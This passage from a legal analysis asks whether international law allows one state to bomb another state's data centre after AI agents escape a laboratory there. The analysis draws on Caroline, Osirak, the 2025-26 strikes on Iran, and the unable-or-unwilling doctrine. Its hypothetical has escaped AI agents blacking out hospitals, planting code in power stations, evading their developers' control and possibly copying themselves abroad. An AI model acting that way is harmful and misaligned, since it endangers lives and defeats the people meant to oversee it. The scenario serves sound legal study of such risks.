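| Grave force by a state, intended or not | No | No | Yes, if A should have expected it |
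| Grave force that a state or a non-state group intended | No | No | No |
| Any event of sufficient scale and effects | No | Yes | Yes |

B's claim at stage 2 therefore succeeds only if B can show both that an attack needs no intention and that it needs no state or human group behind it. The first argument is stronger, because most of the Tallinn Manual's experts accept it and the necessity requirement already protects a state whose accident is over. The second would be new law. A government that relied on it would have to say so publicly, because Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. Other governments would then have to consider whether they wanted the same rule to apply to their own laboratories.

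Even if B won both arguments, not every use of force would be lawful. If the hospitals have power again and B has locked the agents out, a strike on the data centre would be retaliation, which the Charter does not allow. If the agents are still cutting the power, B has something to defend against, but its missiles would hit the territory of a state that has not attacked it.

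## May a state strike before the harm arrives?

At stage 3, B wants to stop a far larger attack that it expects within days. Anticipatory self-defence is the use of force before an armed attack, on the ground that one is imminent. States disagree about whether it is lawful and how close the attack has to be. The ICJ declined to rule on the question in the Nicaragua and Congo cases because the parties had not raised it. The best evidence of what states will accept comes from strikes on nuclear programmes, although the states that owned those programmes still controlled them.

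### How early is too early?

The strictest reading of "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 requires a state to wait until the attack has begun. Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that some states accept force against an imminent attack, while others, especially in the Global South, reject it. The text supports those who reject it. They can also point out that everyone can see an attack once it starts, whereas the evidence of a coming attack is usually intelligence that only the striking state holds. The obvious objection to waiting is that the first blow may be decisive. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, softened the strict reading by arguing that an attack begins once the attacker has irrevocably committed itself. On his view, the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor.

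Supporters of a right to act against imminent attacks usually start with the *Caroline*, an American steamboat. In December 1837 it was carrying supplies to rebels against British rule in Canada. A British force crossed into New York State and set the boat on fire. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the standard and claimed that Britain had met it. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal used the same standard to reject Germany's excuse for invading Norway.

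The *Caroline* is an odd precedent for anticipatory self-defence, because the boat was already supplying the rebels and war was not yet unlawful in 1837. But its facts closely resemble B's problem, since the threat came from private people in a country whose government had not sent them. Britain, the United States and many other Western states accept that self-defence covers imminent attacks. In 2004 a high-level panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General agreed that it does, provided that no other means would deflect the attack and the response is proportionate.

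Webster's test leaves a state almost no time to act, so some governments prefer a looser one. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defence against non-state actors. He would judge imminence by all the circumstances, including how likely the attack is, how much harm it would do, whether it is part of a continuing pattern, and whether the state will have another chance to act effectively with less harm to others. The state need not know where or how the attack will come, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that one is imminent. Britain and Australia publicly endorsed this approach in 2017. It is appealing because terrorists do not mass troops at a border, so a government that waits for an unmistakable sign may miss its last chance to act. Critics objected that Bethlehem had treated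 the legal opinions of powerful states as if they were the practice of all states.

The American *National Security Strategy* of 2002 went further and called for action against emerging threats "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Lawyers call this preventive force, meaning force used against what an adversary might one day do with weapons it may not yet have. Supporters argue that a nuclear or biological attack could kill so many people that even a modest chance of one is intolerable, and that some adversaries will not be deterred. The UN panel replied that a state with good evidence of a distant threat has time to take it to the Security Council, and that letting one state act alone "is to allow all".

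Few states have adopted the preventive view. Even the United States did not rely on it when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. Just Security notes that the United States instead claimed Iraq had materially breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons and that bombing the reactor after it started, which Israel expected within months, would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel was making a last-window argument three decades before Bethlehem's article, but the window was the time left to destroy the reactor before it started, and Israel had no evidence of a coming attack. Iraq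 had no bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was inspecting Iraq's facilities and had found no violation.

Twelve days later, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, strongly condemning the strike as a clear violation of the Charter and stating that Iraq was entitled to redress. Britain's ambassador, Anthony Parsons, echoed Webster in finding no instant or overwhelming necessity. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, voted for the resolution on the narrower ground that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The resolution therefore does not reject anticipatory self-defence in principle. It is still the clearest collective judgment on a strike of this kind. Iran cited it after the attacks of June 2025, as The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reports.

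In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources to dispute the view, long held by many strategists, that the raid was a success. She found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq's nuclear effort had been drifting before the raid. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein committed himself to a secret weapons programme, gave it far more money and staff, and released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. The scientists switched from plutonium to enriching uranium, which was easier to hide. When the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991, Iraq was approaching the ability to build a bomb, and foreign governments had missed much of the work.

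Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and nobody knows how far it would have got with Osirak intact. A defender of the raid could point to both facts, but the finding weakens the claim that 1981 was the last chance to stop Iraq. The raid pushed Iraq from a route to a bomb that inspectors could watch to one they could not.

### Syria and Stuxnet

Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007. It did not acknowledge the strike until 2018 and offered no legal justification at the time. In April 2008 the United States said the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely was one. Syria was no closer to attacking Israel with a nuclear weapon in 2007 than Iraq had been in 1981. Yet the Security Council did not respond, and North Korea was one of the few governments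 to condemn the strike. Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor.

This silence does not amount to approval of preventive strikes, because other governments could not accept a legal claim that Israel had not made, and Syria had little wish to draw attention to a site that it denied was nuclear. Still, the contrast with Osirak may indicate that, in practice, states object less to a strike on a hidden site. Iraq had opened its reactor to inspectors, while Syria had hidden its own. By refusing inspectors at stage 3, A makes itself look more like Syria, even if its reasons are innocent.

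Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges, drew a similarly muted reaction. Iran blamed its enemies but played down the damage and did not claim to have suffered an armed attack. No Iranian attack was in prospect, and the United States and Israel never officially claimed the operation, so they gave no legal justification for it. The operation killed nobody, but it caused only a modest delay. Iran replaced the broken machines within about a year, while its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. If a similar operation could stop the agents for long enough, B would struggle to explain why it had to start with missiles.

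### Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and missile sites on 13 June 2025. Nine days later, American aircraft and missiles struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Israel's deputy attorney-general, Gilad Noam, told the Security Council that the Israeli operation was part of an armed conflict already under way, according to The Jerusalem Post. He also called it a last resort in the last window of opportunity against an existential and immediate threat. The United States justified its strikes as the collective self-defence of Israel in its UN mission's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025). By referring in the letter to the danger from a "potential nuclear device", the United States conceded that Iran did not have one.

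The evidence of imminence was mixed at best. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports the IAEA's estimate that Iran held more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and most of the enrichment work is done by 60. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers, defends the legality of the Israeli operation and argues that Iran had sped up every part of its weapons programme and come very close to being able to assemble a bomb. But the American director of national intelligence had testified in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA had found no proof of a systematic effort to make weapons, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*.

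These assessments may be compatible. Iran may have been within reach of a bomb without having decided to build one, let alone use it. Under the *Caroline* test, B's lawyers would have to ask about the decision to attack. Bethlehem's factors allow more weight to the scale of a nuclear attack and the shrinking opportunity to stop it, but he too required grounds to believe an attack was imminent.

Reactions split along familiar political lines. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself without explaining how Article 51 covered the strikes, and about twenty Arab and Muslim states condemned Israel. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that the Israeli and American attacks both manifestly violated the Charter, because no actual armed attack had occurred and the Security Council had not authorized force.

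Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's previously known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. But the bombing also left outsiders knowing much less. Weiss recounts that Iran told the IAEA on 12 June about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and that inspectors were due to visit the next day. The bombing began on the day of the planned visit. Seventeen months later, the IAEA had still not seen the plant and could not confirm exactly where it was.

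### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They began this much larger campaign by killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days earlier, American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva had agreed to continue their talks.

The United States claimed self-defence against "attacks and ongoing threats" and, again, the collective defence of Israel in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (US Mission to the United Nations, 2026). Israel sent the Council its own letter the same day (Meletis, 2026). The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, made the fullest legal argument in an April statement, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that Iran and its proxies had been attacking the United States and Israel for years, so that an armed conflict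 existed by June 2025 at the latest, and that the ceasefire that month only paused it. In a continuing conflict, he said, a state need not show before each new operation that another attack is imminent.

Rubinstein therefore did not rely on imminence, but he included a version of it as a fallback in a footnote, where he wrote that the last effective opportunity to defend civilians from an Iranian nuclear attack would be before Iran obtained a nuclear weapon. He also cited Bethlehem on the relevance of later opportunities to act. This stretches Bethlehem's principles a long way, because it would let a state strike an adversary that has no weapon and has not decided to use one. Such a strike is hard to distinguish from the preventive force of 2002.

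Critics first disputed the factual case for the war. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) found no indication of an imminent attack on American forces in the Middle East, and estimated that Iran was five to ten years from having missiles that could reach the United States. According to Știrile ProTV's *Raport*, the IAEA said in its last report before the war that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, or confirm the purpose of activity seen in satellite images of the bombed sites. In a letter reproduced in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*, more than 100 international lawyers called the war a clear violation of the UN Charter.

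The claim of a continuing conflict is also hard to square with the facts, since Just Security notes that the American defence secretary had described the strikes of June 2025 as leading to a ceasefire and the end of the war. The legal problem is worse, because the existence of an armed conflict determines whether the laws of war (the rules on how to fight) apply, not whether either side has the right to fight. Just Security therefore calls the argument a red herring and insists that the United States had to show an armed attack by Iran. If an eight-month ceasefire changes nothing, a state that once had a good claim of self-defence could keep using it for years.

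Governments were far less critical than lawyers. France, Germany and the United Kingdom called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the attack was lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported it as a way to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. The Security Council adopted a resolution against Iran's retaliatory strikes on Gulf states. Russia and China abstained because it did not address the earlier attacks on Iran, according to Better World Campaign. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, suggest that the gap between lawyers and governments may reflect a deeper crisis in the law as well as political sympathies. A reply in Just Security, *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), argues that the war was plainly one of aggression.

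The Center for International Policy's article warns that these mild reactions endorse a theory with "no limiting principle", under which any state may attack a neighbour that might someday become dangerous. The concern is reasonable, but it overstates what has happened so far. A government that avoids the legal question has not accepted a new rule, and the United States did not openly claim a right of preventive self-defence. If B bombed A's data centre, it could expect sympathy from its allies, but it would not have a reliable legal precedent.

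The second campaign did not settle the nuclear question either. In April, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said most of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026). A later IAEA report warned of a "loss of continuity of knowledge", as Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* explains. Inspectors had gone so long without access that they could no longer confirm where the material was. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. By November, Iran was raising the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

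It is too early to know whether the two campaigns will push Iran towards a bomb, as the raid on Osirak did with Iraq, but they do show how unreliable a "last window" can be. Israel said in June 2025 that it was acting at the last possible moment, and eight months later it attacked again, partly over the same programme. The first strikes may have reopened the window by setting Iran back. But if the window keeps reopening, other states cannot tell when force has really become the last resort.

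### What changes when nobody is in charge of the threat

A nuclear programme belongs to a government, which must choose to build a weapon, deploy it and then use it before an attack can happen. Other states can bargain with the government or threaten to retaliate at each point, and they may notice its preparations. These opportunities to prevent an attack are the main reason to doubt preventive strikes on nuclear programmes. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite their neighbours' fears, and none has used one in war.

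There may be no such points with an escaped AI. The agents in A already have whatever skills and access they need, and nobody else has to approve their next move. Threats of retaliation may not deter them. They may also give none of the usual warnings, such as an army moving fuel and ammunition before it invades or the speeches a hostile government often makes. Software can sit in a water company's network for months and then open the valves in a second. B's case for acting early is therefore stronger than Israel's was in 1981, when Iraq would have needed years and a political decision to become a nuclear threat.

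The same facts make it harder to prove that an attack is coming. The agents have no leader whose intentions spies can report, so B may know that they could cause a disaster but not whether they will. B might be tempted to treat their abilities as proof of the danger, as the United States did with Iran's potential weapon. Computers offer evidence that reactors do not. The agents may have written their plans in logs, or placed code in B's power stations that B can analyse to learn what it does and when. Code found on B's own machines would be particularly valuable because B would not need A's permission to examine it. The logs are in A, and an air strike could destroy them along with the data centre.

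B can still try to persuade A's ministers even if it cannot negotiate with the AI agents, so it is not entitled to dismiss diplomacy as pointless. A strike could also lead A's government to move its laboratories underground and stop reporting accidents, much as Iraq pursued its nuclear programme in secret after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor.

### The case for letting an AI predict attacks

Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, go unusually far in relaxing the imminence requirement. They would let an AI system authorize force on a state's behalf against a grave threat that is not imminent. They discuss a defending state's own AI and do not consider an escaped one, but B might well use a system like the one they discuss to forecast what the agents in A will do.

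Grimal and Pollard start from the familiar complaint that if a state has to wait until it has suffered losses, its response looks more like unlawful retaliation than defence. Acting years ahead is also hard to justify, because force must be a last resort, and a government can hardly say in 2021 that only force will stop an attack in 2029. Grimal and Pollard propose applying the test of necessity to the later date. A sufficiently capable AI would work through every course of events between the two dates, much as a chess program does. If every peaceful course ended in the attack, force would already be a last resort in 2021. The AI would also have to consider the consequences after the fighting, and could act early only if it calculated that this would cause less harm than waiting.

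The two lawyers also think the law already tolerates more pre-emption than it formally allows. States constantly use propaganda to weaken adversaries long before any attack. The lawyers call this a kind of self-defence by proxy and treat it as a first step towards accepting other pre-emptive acts. They acknowledge that their conclusion is controversial and that existing law generally does not allow pre-emptive force.

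The step from propaganda to force is weak, because most propaganda doesn't need self-defence as a justification. The comparison with chess is even more doubtful. Both players see the whole board, the rules are fixed, and a program can test its skill in millions of games. A government forecasting a war has a few dozen loosely comparable cases and an adversary that hides its forces. Once the state has struck, nobody can find out whether the predicted attack would have happened. Grimal and Pollard regard it as an advantage that an AI may find moves no human can understand, but that would be a serious defect for the Security Council, which has to judge a claim of self-defence afterwards.

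Their proposal would work somewhat better at stage 3 than over eight years, because the forecast would cover only days and B's system could learn from the agents' earlier behaviour. B could reasonably use such a forecast to decide where to look for evidence. But B should not bomb A on the basis of a forecast it cannot explain to other governments. The agents have also broken into B's computers before, and could feed its forecasting system false data.

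### Stage 3 under each view

Under every view, B must still establish the stage 2 claim that harm can be an armed attack even if nobody intended it and no state or human group was behind it. The rest of this comparison assumes that B has done so.

On the strict reading of Article 51, B must wait. It can disconnect the systems at risk, warn its public and take lawful measures short of force. Dinstein's version might allow a strike if the agents had already set off a sequence that would run to completion unless stopped, such as malware counting down inside B's dams. Finding malware there would not be enough on its own, since Buchan concludes that placing it is not even a use of force.

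B could also argue that the blackout at stage 2 was the first in a series of attacks and that the next one belongs to the same series, so B is not anticipating anything. This would be a better version of Rubinstein's argument, because the gap between attacks is likely to be short, the same agents are involved, and there has been no ceasefire. The argument fails if B has since locked the agents out and has no specific evidence that they are coming back.

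An attack expected "within days" makes the *Caroline* test hard for B to meet, because B would have time to deliberate and try other means. It could send A another request, this time with the evidence attached, or go to the Security Council, though the Council may not act. But it would be unreasonable to make B wait until a strike could no longer help. The sensible reading is that B may act at its last chance to prevent a particular attack, if its evidence is strong and nothing milder will work. A's refusal of inspectors supports only the second condition, because it shows that B tried a milder option but not that an attack is coming. If A offered to shut down the agents while engineers from a neutral country watched, B would have to accept the offer or explain why it was inadequate.

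Bethlehem's factors favour B more clearly. The expected harm is large, the agents have struck before, and B need not know which of its cities they will hit. B will probably add that the agents could copy themselves abroad at any time, after which a strike on A would be useless. That risk is real, but the fact that B may lose an option does not make an attack more likely. If governments accepted the risk as proof of imminence, B could have bombed the data centre even at stage 1. B should also have to explain why it could not disable the agents remotely, since Bethlehem asks whether a less harmful opportunity remains.

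A doctrine of preventive force would permit a strike at stage 3 and much earlier, perhaps even before the laboratory had finished training the agents. B's intelligence services would need little more than evidence that the system could become dangerous. But several countries are building AI systems whose developers cannot rule out an escape. If B is one of them, the rule that allows it to bomb A's laboratory would also have allowed A to bomb B's laboratory first.

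## Does a state's inability to contain its AI open its territory to others?

Even if the agents' attack gave B a right of self-defence, B would still have to justify using force on the territory of A, which has attacked nobody. States that strike terrorist groups abroad face the same problem. Some rely on the unable-or-unwilling doctrine, which allows a state to use force on another's territory without consent if the other state cannot or will not stop a threat there. A state that has lost control of an AI seems "unable" almost by definition. But many states and lawyers reject the doctrine, and its supporters had armed groups in mind, not accidents.

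### The steps of the doctrine

The phrase "unable or unwilling" comes from the law of neutrality, under which a state that stays out of a war must keep the warring armies off its territory. If it is unable or unwilling to do so, the side harmed by that failure may act against its enemy there. The Nixon administration relied on this rule in 1970 to justify attacks on North Vietnamese forces in neutral Cambodia. Terranova points out in a 2023 student article, *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, that neutrality law governs wars between states and gives no clear basis for force against private groups.

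In 2012 the American law professor Ashley Deeks proposed conditions for using the doctrine, which Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, summarize. Applied to the example, they amount to roughly the following sequence:

1. B seeks A's consent or cooperation.
2. B compares the threat with A's capacity to stop it, as accurately as it can.
3. B asks A to deal with the threat and gives it enough time to respond.
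4. B judges whether the means A proposes will work, taking account of how A has behaved before.
5. If A still cannot or will not stop the threat, B uses force, but only as much as its defence requires.

Another scholar, Dawood Ahmed, would also require B to tell the Security Council why it considers A ineffective. These conditions all come from academics. Blum and Goldberg found that governments that invoke the doctrine have said very little about its conditions, so B could claim to be following it even if it skipped most of them.

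### What states have said

The doctrine's best-documented use was against the Islamic State group in Syria. In a September 2014 letter, the United States told the United Nations that it could act in self-defence against attacks from a country whose government was "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Canada, Turkey and Australia sent similar letters to the Security Council in 2015. Belgium was more cautious in its letter of June 2016, relying on the fact that Islamic State had occupied part of Syria over which the Syrian government did not, at the time, exercise effective control. France, Denmark and Norway avoided the doctrine and cited Security Council resolutions that condemned the group's terrorism.

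Syria replied that military action without its government's cooperation distorted Article 51. Russia insisted on either consent or a Security Council mandate, although in 2002 it had used the doctrine's language to justify strikes on Chechen rebels in Georgia.

The doctrine has thin support for a rule that would bind every state. Terranova reports a 2016 survey by Deeks and Elena Chachko, which found that ten states had endorsed it explicitly and three implicitly. Another fourteen entries were ambiguous, one of them covering all the Gulf Cooperation Council's members. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected. The ten explicit endorsers include Russia, which had already changed its position, and the survey did not classify more than 150 other members of the United Nations.

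The objections have since become more systematic. Mexico, which convened an informal Security Council meeting on the subject in 2021, has warned that such letters could widen the exceptions to the ban on force without states agreeing to the change. Brazil maintains that only an attack by a state, or one attributable to a state, triggers the right of self-defence. Blum and Goldberg note that France, which bombed Islamic State in Syria, seemed to take a narrower view of self-defence in a 2019 document on cyber operations.

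Belgium's wording would probably not help B at stages 2 and 3. The agents control some machines, but A's police can still enter the building, so A has not lost control of its territory. Mahmoudi and Moradinasab (2024), in *تحليل العلاقة بين الذكاء الاصطناعي والدول الفاشلة*, imagine an AI that holds territory in practice, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan. Belgium's wording would cover such an AI, but the agents in this example hold no territory.

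### Should inability count at all?

Terranova wants to drop the word "unable". She expects armed groups to acquire AI weapons and defences to lag behind, especially in the least-developed countries, some of which struggle even to provide affordable internet access. If inability were enough, she argues, stronger states could enter those countries after almost any such attack. She would allow force only if the territorial state refuses both to deal with the threat itself and to accept help. In her example, terrorists in a poor country launch a swarm of drones at crowds abroad. The victim state must first offer its own defences to that country, and may act alone only if the country turns down help that could reasonably work.

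This would be an improvement for an AI accident. At stage 2, B would have to offer A its engineers before it could consider missiles, and if A let them in, the doctrine would not apply. But Terranova adds that the victim state may go further without approval if, after working with the territorial state, it decides that the agreed help is not enough. That exception restores much of the "unable" limb, since A would again be exposed to force because a joint effort had failed, and B would again decide whether it had.

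As a fallback, Terranova would keep the "unable" limb but encourage the victim state to show that it is better able to stop the threat than the territorial state. She reasons that self-defence cannot justify futile force. She is writing about groups that use AI as a weapon, but the idea is more useful for an escaped AI, because B may be no better than A at containing it.

### Who judges, and against what standard?

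In practice, B decides whether A is unable, and nobody has to check its judgment before it acts. Blum and Goldberg ask whether a state's ability should be judged by its efforts or its results. Russia attacked the rebels in Georgia even though Georgia had been trying to act against them, because Russia considered those efforts unsatisfactory. A test of results alone would be far too broad, because it could have opened France and Belgium to foreign air strikes after their security services failed to prevent the Paris attacks of 2015.

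A test based on results would be even worse for an AI, because B could declare A unable to contain it as soon as the laboratory lost control. A's government may still be able to cut the power to the building, even if no engineer can make the agents obey.

The better test is whether B can do something effective that A cannot. A will usually have the advantage because the data centre is on its territory. Its police can reach the site before B's aircraft, and its grid operator can disconnect the building without killing anyone. If B knows of a flaw that could be used to stop the agents, it can tell A. B could still pass the test if the agents had locked A's police out of a site with its own generators and A had no weapons that could destroy it. Such inability should be rare in a functioning state. If A could cut the power but doesn't, B is really accusing it of being unwilling, not unable.

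B may be no more able than A to stop the agents. Islamic State survived for years in Syria despite Syrian attacks and substantial foreign intervention, so a government's failure does not prove that outsiders would succeed. If nothing B can do is likely to work, A's inability does not give B a reason to bomb A. B should therefore have to say publicly what it expects force to achieve, in terms that engineers from other countries can assess.

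### How long must B wait?

When Lord Ashburton defended the burning of the *Caroline* in 1842, he complained that an American militia regiment had stood by on a neighbouring island while the rebels fired on British territory, and asked how long a government could reasonably be expected to wait. In an article on Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, Michael Schmitt answered that the defender should wait for a reasonable period, which depends on the threat it faces. That is sensible but incomplete, because A also needs enough time to do what B asks.

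At stage 2, if patients are still dying, the wait may be only hours, as it is before a remote shutdown. If A's measures are working, the intrusion should stop, and B can check this on its own networks. If it has stopped, B has to give A more time, even if the investigation is slow. B should also extend the deadline if A is making progress and the extra risk is small.

At stage 3, B has days. It should make its request as soon as it has credible intelligence, because it cannot fairly rely on urgency that it created by keeping quiet. Deeks's condition about past behaviour also matters. B has some reason to trust A's promises if A shared its logs and acted quickly at stage 2, but it can reasonably set a shorter deadline if A concealed the first intrusion.

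The need for secrecy is the strongest reason for B to strike without asking A first, but it rarely justifies not asking at all. According to some reports, the United States did not tell Pakistan about its 2011 plan to capture or kill Osama bin Laden because it did not trust the Pakistani security services to keep it secret. B might similarly fear that agents in A's networks would read its message and copy themselves elsewhere. To reduce that risk, B can have an ambassador deliver the request on paper, and it can ask A to act without revealing its own military plans.

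A's refusal of inspectors does not by itself make it unwilling. Some supporters of the doctrine might argue that a state that cannot deal with a threat is unwilling if it refuses to let others do so. Blum and Goldberg consider this conclusion hasty, because a government may refuse foreign troops for fear of losing authority at home or becoming a target itself. A might also worry that B's inspectors would steal the laboratory's technology. These are good reasons to reject a particular team of inspectors, but they do not excuse A from stopping the agents. If A neither acts nor offers B another way to check that it has acted, B has a much better case for calling it unwilling.

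### What B would owe a blameless state

Blum and Goldberg would keep both limbs of the doctrine but attach different consequences to them. They argue that the right to enter an innocent state's territory rests on necessity rather than self-defence, which justifies force only against an attacker. B would then not have to show that the agents are an attacker in the legal sense, but it would face the objections to pleading necessity for the use of force, which Blum and Goldberg acknowledge. They also ask whether the doctrine would permit a state to bomb a foreign chemical plant that threatened an environmental disaster across the border, a case much closer to a data centre running escaped agents than a terrorist camp is.

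Blum and Goldberg take their model from the American law of trespass. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that staying was prudent but made the shipowner pay for the damage. The dock owner would have lost that claim if the danger had been the dock owner's fault. Blum and Goldberg apply the same reasoning to states, so an intervener owes compensation to a state that was unable to stop the threat but not to one that was unwilling.

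They define "unwilling" narrowly for this purpose, as something like deliberate indifference to the duty to prevent attacks from one's territory, so mere negligence would not be enough. Their reasons include that outsiders are poor judges of a government's domestic priorities and that the state using force is usually the richer one. They think the United States should have compensated Pakistan for harm from the bin Laden raid even if Pakistan's government had known where he was, unless it also sympathized with his war. By this standard, B would owe A compensation at stage 2 if A had tried everything. A would probably keep its claim at stage 3 too if it refused to admit inspectors in order to protect military secrets but was still trying to stop the agents.

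B would have to pay for damage to neighbouring buildings and for harm to bystanders, such as the family of a guard killed in a strike. The proposal excludes damage to equipment and facilities that the attackers use. This makes sense for a terrorist group's weapons store, but not for a commercial data centre whose machines the agents used, if the owner had simply rented space to the laboratory and did nothing wrong. For AI accidents, the exclusion should depend on whether the owner was at fault.

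The proposal is fairer than the law as most international lawyers understand it. Blum and Goldberg call their position novel and acknowledge the prevailing view that a justified act creates no duty to make reparation. But they point out that Article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must still compensate for material loss, and that Hungary accepted a duty to compensate in the Danube dams case.

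Rich states might treat compensation as the price of an attack. Blum and Goldberg reply that payment would hardly affect a decision that depends mainly on security. They may be right, but then the duty to pay would not restrain B much either, and would mainly ensure that A's citizens do not bear the cost of protecting B's.

### Strong laboratories, weak hosts

States have mostly used this kind of argument against weaker neighbours or states that had lost control of some of their territory. Terranova's examples include strikes by apartheid South Africa in Zambia in 1980, Israel in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey in northern Iraq in 1996. The leading AI laboratories, by contrast, are in the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons. This might seem to answer the complaint about bullying, since the states most likely to lose control of an advanced AI are also the best able to defend themselves.

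The case of an escaped AI strengthens the complaint. Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory blacked out hospitals in Canada and the US government could not stop them. Both governments have endorsed the doctrine, so if the blackout counted as an armed attack, Canada could in principle bomb a data centre in Virginia. Hardly anyone expects the United States to accept that. A doctrine that strong states apply to others but would not tolerate at home looks more like a privilege than a rule. It would also be hardest to use against the states where an AI is most likely to escape.

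The countries most exposed to the doctrine may be those that host foreign companies' data centres. A middle-income country with cheap power and a small army is a more realistic case than the least-developed countries Terranova worries about, few of which are likely to have enough electricity for a large AI facility. The host government could probably disconnect the building, but the people who understand the agents would be in the company's home country, and so, perhaps, would the only credentials that can shut the agents down remotely.

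If B faced such a host, it would have to ask both the host and the company's home state for help. It could not call force necessary while the home state was able to shut the agents down remotely. The host might want to cut the power but hesitate because the company, or a powerful government behind it, threatened to withdraw investment. That would be a reason for B to press the company and its home state before it considers bombing the host. If B did strike, the host would have a good claim to compensation under Blum and Goldberg's approach. Their approach leaves open whether B could recover the money from the company's home state, whose poor regulation may have caused the escape.

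## What could force lawfully be aimed at, and would it contain the AI?

Force used in self-defence must be necessary, meaning that no reasonable alternative would stop the attack, and proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than the defence requires. Both limits are settled customary law, though Article 51 doesn't mention them. B would also have to follow the law of armed conflict, which restricts what it may target regardless of its reasons for fighting. How these rules apply to an escaped AI depends heavily on technical facts, above all whether the AI runs only in the building that B wants to hit.

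### Necessity and proportionality

Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, sets out both tests. The paper is about whether a defending government should let AI advise it on these tests, but the same tests apply when the threat is an AI. The alternatives to force include negotiations, sanctions, police action and, if the attack came through computers, cyber defences. B need not have tried them all, as long as it could reasonably expect them to fail. B should normally demand an end to the attack first, unless that would be futile.

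While an attack is under way, lawyers presume almost conclusively that peaceful means are inadequate. This presumption makes sense when an army is invading, but it is less convincing at stage 2, when B may still be able to take its grid's controls offline.

Roscini calls force necessary if the victim could not effectively protect itself without it. That supports Terranova's point that self-defence cannot justify futile force. A small country may resist a large invader even if it is sure to lose, but that does not mean B may use futile force. The small country is fighting its attacker on its own soil, while B would be bombing a state that has not attacked it.

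Lawyers measure proportionality in two ways. Some compare the response with the attack. The ICJ seemed to do this in *Oil Platforms*, where it found an American operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates, among other targets, out of proportion to a mine that damaged one warship and killed nobody. Most scholars, including Roscini, compare the response with its defensive purpose, because the first method could deny a state the only means by which it could defend itself. B will prefer the second method at stage 3, when it wants to prevent something much worse than the forty deaths it has already suffered.

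The purpose of the force also limits what B may do. Roscini lists the factors that courts and scholars consider: the force's duration, location, targets, weapons and total damage, including damage to third states. If the attacker is a non-state group, the response may target only that group. It may not target the host state's infrastructure, even military infrastructure, unless the group uses it or the host is responsible for the attack.

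This exception is hard to apply to AI because the agents use not just the data centre but the same power stations and telephone exchanges as everyone else in A. If any use by the agents were enough to justify a strike, B could bomb much of A's infrastructure. The exception should cover only what mainly serves the agents, such as the data centre or its own substation.

### What bombing a data centre achieves

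On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that hit nearby, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the attacks the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

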